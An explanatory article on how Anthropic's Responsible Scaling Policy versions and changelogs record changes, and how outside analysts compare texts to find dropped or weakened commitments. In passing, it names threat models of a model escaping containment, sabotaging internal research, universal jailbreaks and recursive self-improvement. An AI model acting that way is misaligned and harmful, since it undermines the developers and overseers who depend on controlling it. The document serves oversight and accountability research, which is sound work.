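# Anthropic's public changelog for its Responsible Scaling Policy, and how outsiders check it

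## What the policy promises to record, and where the records are

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from the company's own AI models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. The company has revised the policy eight times since, including five times in 2026.

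Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic can rewrite it. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its commitments first has to know which version was in force on a given day and how it differed from the one before. Outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's own records for both.

### How the policy works

The policy is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further analysis when a model reaches them. Version 1.0 arranged these as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy. Each level had rules for deploying a model and for storing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic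 committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

In version 1.0, the term "ASL" could refer to a set of safeguards or to a model that needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024, version 2.0) used the term only for safeguards and paired each "Capability Threshold" with "Required Safeguards". For example, the ASL-3 security and deployment standards applied if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

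Version 3.0 changed the structure again in February 2026. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a table with three columns: the threshold, what Anthropic plans to do about it alone, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide column unilaterally. The policy still uses "ASL" as a name for protections already in place. A reader who tracks one term across versions can therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in commitment, or the reverse.

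Small differences in the wording of a threshold can decide whether a model or a company has crossed it. Under version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was met if Anthropic determined that "a model" could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Version 3.4 requires either that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that the company "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic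 judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Under the 3.0 wording, which referred to "a model", the company might have reached a different conclusion.

The procedure for changing the policy has been fairly stable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate Anthropic body. Board approval and consultation with the LTBT date from version 1.0, and version 2.0 named the two proposers. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT the power to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports (its periodic public assessments of the risks from its models) and to approve the reviewers, but the LTBT still has only a consultative role in changes to the policy itself. The procedure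 includes no period for public comment, so outsiders normally see a revision after Anthropic has approved it.

### Three records

A checker needs the updates page, the document changelog and, where one exists, the redline.

The updates page on Anthropic's site lists every version of the policy with a link to its PDF, followed by dated notes, some of which summarise a revision. It is the quickest way to learn that a revision exists, and the links let anyone retrieve the older texts. Not every note marks a new version. In 2026, Anthropic also used the page to announce a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (10 February), a revised policy on reporting noncompliance (24 March) and a new Risk Report (14 August). Anthropic can edit the page later, so stored copies are useful. The notes on versions 2.1 to 3.3 are the same in copies from 1 July and 13 November 2026.

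Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page has a similar purpose to the changelog and is easily confused with it. The page archives former goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety targets that the RSP requires. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic completed a goal on internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) and moved it to this page. Such changes alter the Roadmap but not the text of the RSP.

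The document changelog, the list of changes at the end of the policy PDF, often gives more detail than the updates page. For the July 2026 revision, Anthropic wrote on the updates page only that it had revised the automated-research threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the document, it explained that the problem was whether the threshold would count as crossed if overall AI progress held steady or slowed, but would have been dramatically slower still without AI tools. It specified there that the threshold would not count as crossed in that case.

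Each new PDF repeats the entries for all earlier versions, but Anthropic has edited old entries. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, the October 2024 entry mentions having "our Board of Directors" approve evaluations in advance; from version 3.0 onward, the wording is "our Board". The edit is harmless, but it is a reason to read each entry in the PDF where it first appeared.

A redline is a PDF that marks the words added and deleted since the previous version. It is the only one of the three records that can show a change nobody summarised. It doesn't include the reasons for changes, and it marks a reworded obligation the same way as a corrected comma. Where Anthropic has not supplied a redline, a checker can run a diff to compare the two PDFs word by word. The same diff can be used to check a redline that Anthropic did supply.

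Outsiders can now also partly check the changelog against the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. That section covers the two revised thresholds, coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review.

### How the promise to log changes has changed

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that updates would be "noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented". An appendix headed "Version History" had one entry, for the initial version. The promise covered the existence and timing of an update but did not require Anthropic to list what had changed.

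Anthropic added that obligation in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Versions 2.1 and 2.2 contain the same sentence. Taken literally, "any differences" means every change, so a complete redline would meet the standard but a prose summary would not.

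Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened the rule on when Anthropic must share a new version. The deadline is now "prior to or on its effective date" rather than before it takes effect, so a revision published that same morning complies. This may also have resolved an existing doubt. The page's notes on versions 2.1 and 2.2 bear the same dates as the versions themselves, and if Anthropic published the texts on those days, whether it met the earlier deadline depended on the time of day. Neither the page's note on 3.0 nor the document changelog mentions the new timing. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to record "the differences" rather than "any differences", a change too slight to read much into. Version 3.4 keeps the 3.0 sentence.

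These clauses all concern the policy document. The promise about the updates page is newer and is not in the policy. In its note of 2 April 2026, which accompanied version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that it would log all further changes "both on this page and in a changelog in the policy document itself". If Anthropic recorded a change in the PDF but not on the page, it would break that promise but still comply with the RSP. This could matter to an auditor, because under the RSP Anthropic commissions a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, and a promise on a web page is not obviously one of them.

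### The versions

The table is based on the changelog in version 3.4 and on the 13 November 2026 copy of the updates page, which lists no version later than 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Change summary on the updates page | Change summary in the document | Redline linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | No | "Initial version" | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No list of changes | Yes, eleven headed items | No |
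| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Very brief | No, a pointer to a separate post | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The public record is least detailed for the largest changes to the policy. Versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two large rewrites, have no redlines, perhaps because a redline of a full rewrite would be hard to read. Version 2.1 has no redline either, and that reason does not fit it, since Anthropic described it as a set of minor updates. For version 3.0, the document changelog has only two sentences and refers readers to the announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) explained some of its thinking behind the new policy. The announcement is a web page separate from the PDF, so a checker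 should store a copy of it too.

### The October 2024 entry

Unlike the other entries on the page, the one for version 2.0 consists mostly of non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards. These include four layers of protection against misuse, from access controls to the detection of jailbreaks after the fact, and a long list of security measures. The difference probably reflects what the page was for. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic described the page as a place for plans and evaluation details that would help others discuss best practices. It put the list of changes in the PDF.

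The entry ends with an admission. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four instances in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements":

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguity in version 1.0 could be taken to require.
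- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step.
- In one domain it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold safety buffer in version 1.0, a margin meant to trigger a warning well before a model became dangerous.

Anthropic, assessing its own conduct, judged that all four posed minimal risk, and the page includes no outside check on that judgment. The disclosure is still specific enough to be useful, but it is not in the document changelog.

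The two records are worth reading together here, because the same revision relaxed several of the requirements Anthropic had missed. It extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement to make informal forecasts. In the document changelog, Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because frequent testing put pressure on the quality of the tests, and dropped the buffer because evaluation science was immature. Both reasons may be good, but a reader of the changelog alone would not know that the company had just missed the deadline, or that it had run evaluations not designed to establish the buffer.

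### Who checks

A small group of outsiders does most of this reading. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Garrison Lovely covers the AI industry as a journalist and writes the newsletter *Obsolete*. SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an organisation that began in Oxford and whose research includes AI developers' safety policies. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' published policies.

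In May 2025, shortly after version 2.2 came out, Greenblatt praised Anthropic for keeping the updates page but noted that only the latest change had a redline. Anthropic has since linked one for each of the four small revisions of 2026. By November it had not added redlines for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, so anyone checking those versions still has to compare the texts themselves.

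## Comparing a summary with the full text

Anthropic's summaries tend to describe what a revision adds. To find out what it removes, a checker has to start from the older text and look for each of its commitments in the newer one:

1. Download both PDFs from the updates page. List every commitment in the older one, with its deadline and any numbers, and include the footnotes and appendices.
2. Find the counterpart of each commitment in the newer PDF. Search for the subject as well as the wording, because Anthropic renames things between versions.
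3. Put the two passages side by side and mark the commitment as kept, reworded, weakened or gone.
4. Look for every weakened or missing commitment in the document changelog, then on the updates page. Note whether Anthropic named the loss, covered it with a general statement or left it out.

A search can miss a passage that is still in the policy. Text copied from the PDF of version 2.0, for example, can lose the letters "ff" and run words together. Anthropic also sometimes makes the same promise in several places, so a checker needs to find every instance before deciding what happened to the promise.

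### A simple case: version 3.2

Version 3.2 is easy to check because the changelog and the full policy agree. The changelog lists the Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers over external review and a requirement to brief the Trust regularly.

Under the older rules, in version 3.0, Anthropic chose reviewers "in consultation with the Board and LTBT", so the company made the final choice. It had to commission a review only when a Risk Report covered a "highly capable" model and was "significantly redacted". The Trust could declare a report significantly redacted, but it had no stated power to request a review if the models did not meet the capability test. The changes listed on the changelog page therefore match real differences in the policy text.

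The briefings partly restore a promise from 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised the board and the Trust a quarterly report on how it was carrying out the policy, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". Version 2.0 did not include that promise, and version 3.0 did not require the briefings, so a checker who compares only neighbouring versions would count them as a new gain.

### The promise to define ASL-4

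The best-known dispute about the changelog concerns a promise from the first version of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". A page later, it committed more specifically to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and ASL-5 evaluations before it trained an ASL-4 model. In the chapter on ASL-3, it promised a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and "warning sign" evaluations, which are tests designed to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed to have rules ready for the next model without having to write all the levels at the start.

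None of these sentences is in version 2.0. Instead, Anthropic said it would add the capability thresholds for ASL-4 to the policy and was "currently working on" them. It also said it would test any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. Another passage made the same test a condition of training such models. The thresholds would have to exist before Anthropic could run the test, so version 2.0 still implied part of the old promise. But it dropped the explicit deadline, the promise of warning-sign evaluations, and the extension to ASL-5 and beyond.

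The document changelog for version 2.0 doesn't mention this. The closest item is about replacing prespecified evaluations with a broader argument that a model is far enough from the thresholds. That might explain why Anthropic no longer wanted to define warning-sign tests in advance, but it doesn't cover the deadline. At least one outsider noticed the missing ASL-4 requirement and listed it, with a question mark, among other thoughts on the new version in a comment on Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024).

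In March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" its promise to have each level's evaluations ready before it built models of the level below. It argued that the approach added needless complexity, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. The thresholds in that version give the argument some support, since AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic said it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

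The promise therefore disappeared in two stages. Version 2.0 dropped its wording, and version 2.1 replaced the remaining passage about ASL-4 with the general commitment. A reader who trusted the changelog would date the whole change to March 2025, more than five months late. It is unclear from the PDFs whether Anthropic believed that the 2.0 text still contained the commitment, or noticed the omission and corrected it at the next opportunity.

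Anthropic reported on its updates page that, in version 2.1, it had "adopted a general commitment to reevaluate our Capability Thresholds". The page still omits the commitment that this one replaced.

### The *Obsolete* article

The omission became news in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had reached ASL-3 without first publicly defining ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to do so.

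An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision, which had changed how ASLs worked. The spokesperson also pointed to the past versions on the company's website and disputed that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, because updates had to go through an approval process. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article but replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the policy still lacked.

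The disagreement was partly about what it means to "define ASL-4". Version 2.1 had a threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On safeguards, Anthropic wrote only that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards for such a model and planned to explain "what those entail in a future update". So it had defined a capability level that would call for ASL-4, but not the ASL-4 safeguards. This met the promise then in force, which concerned thresholds, but not the 2023 promise, because the policy did not set out the warning-sign evaluations.

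Lovely also corrected the article's account of the record. The updated version says that the page's version history does not explicitly flag the change, but that a redline PDF linked there discusses it. This is slightly off, because the only redline on the page at the time compared version 2.2 with 2.1 and could not have marked an earlier deletion. The discussion was presumably the 2.1 changelog entry, reprinted at the end of the file. A reader commenting under Obsolete's article gave better directions, pointing to the very bottom of version 2.1 or the version history in 2.2. The same reader asked Lovely to make clear that Anthropic had put the change in its changelog, "albeit not so explicitly on their website".

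That comment is a fair summary of the evidence. Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped a promise and that the web page did not show it. The word "quietly" in the headline fits the updates page and version 2.0, but by May 2025 the admission had been in the policy document for nearly two months. Checking the last page of the PDF would have prevented the error. Anthropic's replies were also incomplete, because the spokesperson's answer led to the October 2024 changelog, which does not record the dropped promise.

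### What the changelog for version 2.0 left out

Anthropic dropped several commitments in version 2.0, including the ASL-4 promise. It introduced that version's changelog with "We describe the most notable changes below", although it promised in the same document to record "any differences". The table compares some of the commitments in the 1.0 and 2.0 PDFs with any mention of them in the changelog.

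| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | In the document changelog? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models every three months | Test "routinely"; assess fully once six months of improvements have accumulated | The longer interval is there, the word "routinely" is not |
| Keep inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days | "Any necessary retention of logs" | Only under a general statement |
| At ASL-3, limit access to training techniques and model settings to staff who need it | Not in the policy | Only under a general statement |
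| At ASL-3, join a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and incidents to other labs | Not in the policy | No |
| Guard against theft of a model and against its escape | Guard against theft and tampering by malicious actors | Not directly |
| Quarterly implementation report to the board and LTBT | Regular updates to the board on noncompliance | No |
| Manage plans and finances to support a pause | Prepare staff and procedures for a pause | No |
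| Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | May lower safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | No |

The general statement in the table is the changelog item on "more outcome-focused" safeguards. In it, Anthropic said it would now specify overall standards "rather than detailing specific operational and technical safeguards", so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. This is an honest description of the change, but a reader cannot tell from it which safeguards Anthropic removed.

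Stein-Perlman compared the security measures in the old and new ASL-3 standards and found that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics and that the new standard was vaguer. He also noted that Anthropic had promised in the original policy to provide a list of security measures tied to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND published its report in May 2024, but the list never appeared.

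A checker who reads only the PDFs can overstate this loss. On the updates page for October 2024, Anthropic listed a non-binding plan to restrict employees' access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings used to train a model), which is close to the commitment it had removed from the policy. Part of the commitment had become a plan in another document, and neither searching for the old wording nor comparing the PDFs would show where it went.

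Stein-Perlman later changed his mind about whether the loss of detail was bad, after another reader pointed out that the new standard was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against and how it should validate its defences. He agreed that committing to particular measures in advance could waste resources, and said that strong versions of the newer approach would need external auditing. He was still right that Anthropic had removed the specifics.

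He also found that the policy had moved from "containment" to "security". In version 1.0, containment covered the risk that a model might escape during internal use or be stolen. Version 2.0 defines its security standards only in terms of malicious actors. The closest item in the changelog is about autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic explained there that this ability would now prompt further evaluation rather than automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The practical effect was small at the time because, even in version 1.0, Anthropic did not expect an ASL-3 model to be able to escape and survive.

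The word "routinely" in the table is another of Stein-Perlman's examples. Anthropic would run a quick check routinely, and a full assessment if six months of improvements had built up. He pointed out that quick checks at five and a half and seven and a half months would delay the full assessment past six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision read the text as requiring a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention, but wanted the company to write down a clear rule that outsiders could hold it to.

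In the same discussion, a reader relayed the view of someone at SaferAI that version 2.0 was weaker and vaguer than version 1.0. Someone replied part by part, agreeing that the policy was vaguer and that the threshold for automated AI research was much higher. They found the deployment standard somewhat weaker and the security standard no weaker, though the security standard was vague in both versions. They also disputed that the old policy had been precise. A part-by-part comparison is more useful to a checker than a verdict on the whole document, because a single revision can loosen one rule and leave another unchanged.

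The promise to prepare financially for pauses is a clearer case of a commitment that Anthropic dropped without logging the change. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". It would use the pause to put safety measures in place while its partners kept access to existing models. Version 2.0, released in 2024, has no financial promise. It still requires Anthropic to pause training if a model would need ASL-3 security that is not ready. Anthropic also said it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses" and promised internal procedures for pausing. The changelog item on "procedural commitments", where the loss of the financial promise belongs, lists only additions.

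The exception in the last row of the table may matter most, given what happened later. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its rules, but only after consulting governments, if, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic widened this to cases where another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Stein-Perlman quoted the two passages together and thought the idea acceptable, though he wanted Anthropic to commit to a much louder warning. The changelog doesn't mention the exception.

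### A mistaken accusation

Comparing texts can also produce false alarms. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its own thresholds. Under the main text of version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at least half the time on "the tasks listed" in an appendix. In its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic treated success on its set of tasks as a "yellow line", a warning level below the real threshold. To Stein-Perlman, Anthropic seemed to have quietly downgraded the threshold.

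Another reader checked the appendix and found that it described a type of task, one that would take an expert two to eight hours, and gave the listed tasks as examples. On that reading, the threshold was success on this type of task in general, and Anthropic could use five examples as a warning test. The reader concluded that the company had not clearly changed its policy. The test was still a poor warning, because nothing showed that the five tasks were easier than the rest. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, apologised, and kept the original text in a footnote.

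The document supported both readings, since its main text pointed to a fixed list and its appendix to a broader category. When a comparison seems to show a broken promise, a checker should therefore read every passage that defines the disputed term before publishing. A company that defines a threshold in two incompatible ways is also partly to blame for the confusion.

### Version 3.0 and the pause

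A summary of version 3.0 should mention that it drops the requirement that Anthropic pause regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic itself called the original policy's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

Anthropic's updates page has only two short paragraphs on version 3.0. In them, Anthropic called the new version "a comprehensive rewrite", linked to its reasoning, and described the new Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The changelog in the policy document adds no detail and only points to the announcement.

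In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It explained that the higher levels of the old policy might be impossible for one company to meet. A careful reader could infer that Anthropic had given up some obligations, but the word "pause" does not appear in the post, and Anthropic did not plainly state there that the old commitment had ended.

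The change is clearest in the introduction to the policy itself, where Anthropic acknowledged that its previous policy had committed it to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It then said of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader of the introduction would understand the change, even though Anthropic left it out of both summaries.

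An appendix to version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Outside these two situations, the policy contains no general duty to pause. Anthropic made this clearer five weeks later, when it wrote in its note on version 3.1 that it remained free to pause "even if not required by the RSP".

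Whether the change was justified is a separate question from whether Anthropic recorded it well. In the announcement, Anthropic argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards needed government help. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. If that was the realistic alternative, openly rewriting the policy was the better choice, and a checker who marked every dropped commitment as a failure would miss this.

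GovAI reached a similar view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), after setting out how the new policy works and what had changed. It judged that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. It valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, but cautioned that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their policies without adopting anything comparable.

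## Judging a change that is called minor

Some disputes concern changes that Anthropic disclosed but described as minor. A small edit can have a significant effect, since a single footnote can determine whom a security rule covers.

A checker can test the label "minor" by asking who or what the rule no longer covers, and whether its requirements became stricter or looser. Even a short edit deserves a close reading if Anthropic was about to release a model or announce a finding that the old wording would have affected. But timing alone proves little, because companies often discover the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it.

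### Version 2.2 and the insiders

On its updates page, Anthropic called version 2.2 of 14 May 2025 "a minor revision" that amended a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so an employee who is either sophisticated or compromised by a state now falls outside the standard, where previously the employee had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state.

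Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access, and Anthropic still promised "robust controls" against that group. The definitions overlap, because an employee who has no access today but could request it fits both.

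The revision therefore lowered the standard, and Anthropic said so on the page. Eight days later, on 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

The next day, Greenblatt objected that he doubted the change was small, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. He guessed that the phrase covered any work with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, which could include a large share of technical staff. The standard still required protection against organised criminals, but hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's access, so he was sceptical that Anthropic could stop them without meeting the old standard. He added that employees would lose an easy way to judge security, which is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves.

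Anthropic gave reasons in the document changelog that it left off the page. For the weapons threshold, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than from theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft did not much affect that risk. For the lower of its two automated-research thresholds, the main danger was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

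Greenblatt disagreed on both points. He argued that thieves might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A careless or hostile developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 security also had to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including some far more capable than Opus 4. His case is stronger for those later models than for the one Anthropic was releasing. He had some sympathy for lighter security at the weapons threshold. As late as February 2026, Anthropic judged that a successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the research threshold.

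Greenblatt's more serious concern was that Anthropic might already have broken the policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. He suspected that the measures Anthropic had ready at that point met the new standard but not the old one, because he saw little other reason for it to change the rule.

Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, and deleted any copies of the weights held elsewhere. Or a late security assessment might have found a gap, which the company covered with interim measures until it revised the policy. Either course could have complied, because the policy permits interim measures that "provide the same level of assurance", such as moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic might also have decided only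 after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Greenblatt hoped this was not what happened, and thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

Another possibility is that Anthropic always read the old footnote as excluding staff with access to the weights. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decides what unintentionally ambiguous text means, and Anthropic aims to clarify it in the next update. The word "explicitly" in the changelog is consistent with this possibility, but the company did not describe the change as a clarification.

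Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the public record, because they would need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 required ASL-3, what security it had that day, and how many employees the new exclusion covered. The first two should be in internal reports that Anthropic must share with its board and the LTBT but need only summarise in public. Outsiders can establish that Anthropic lowered the standard eight days before announcing that it was using that standard. The answer still matters because Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, which makes them the baseline for later models.

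### Two accounts of version 3.1

With version 3.1, Anthropic's own records conflict. The main change was to the threshold for automated AI research. After version 3.0 was published, readers pointed out that its phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one was ambiguous. It could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. These can differ a great deal, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

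The table compares the note on the updates page with the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| | Updates page | Document changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Changes listed | Two, plus smaller edits | Three, plus minor edits |
| Research threshold | "a clearer definition" | "some substantive changes" to fit the underlying intent |
| Freedom to pause | Listed | Listed |
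| Use of internal feedback on Risk Reports | Not listed | Listed |
| Overall description | Two "minor updates", neither a significant change of substance | Mostly clarification, with no significant change of substance |

The missing item is small. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may use the comments it collects from staff on draft Risk Reports to improve the reports themselves. The difference over the threshold matters more, because Anthropic denied in both records that the change was significant but admitted only in the PDF that it had changed the substance.

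Older versions of the policy show what changed. Version 2.2 measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 effective compute grew each year by factors of 4.2 from extra computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training, which multiply to about 35. Two years of such growth in one year would be a factor of 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

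In version 3.0, Anthropic still compared the pace of progress with that of 2018–2024. In version 3.1, it instead used "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI contributions to research. In its example, a baseline of ninefold growth a year would have to rise to 81-fold.

An outsider can estimate growth between 2018 and 2024 from public data. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI, and the company has most of the evidence needed to estimate it well. The new baseline also makes the threshold easier to reach if progress without AI would have slowed since 2024, and harder if it would have sped up. "A clearer definition" is a poor description of this change, though it does fit the choice between progress and productivity.

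### Flat progress and version 3.4

The new measure soon caused a problem, which Anthropic addressed in version 3.4. Suppose, for example, that AI progress ran at 10 units a year before AI tools made much difference. A chip shortage would now cut the pace to 5, but AI tools double it back to 10.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic would compare the actual pace of 10 with the 5 it would expect without AI. The pace has doubled, which meets that part of the test. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example that rate is 10, so progress would have to reach 20 to cross the threshold. AI tools would then have to quadruple the expected pace of 5 rather than double it.

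Adding a second comparison can only make the test harder to pass. Anthropic also made it harder by requiring that continuing the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the old text required only that it "could lead" to this. On the updates page, Anthropic did not say whether either change made the test easier or harder to pass.

Anthropic did give its reasons in the PDF. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If other factors keep cancelling out the gains from AI, there may be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same pace. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on those factors persisting. In the example, the pace would double as soon as the chip shortage ended.

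Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic was close to the threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. In the public report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible".

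METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

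With estimates this close to two, the choice of baseline could decide the result, and outsiders can't check whether it did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It described the redactions as aimed at information that could help other AI developers.

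### The November 2026 determination

Anthropic soon published its own conclusion in the documents for its share offering. Zinner traced how the relevant passage changed over two weeks. In the original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, and it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

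Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had similarly argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold already looked crossed. She works at METR but had not seen its unredacted report, and relied on the public version.

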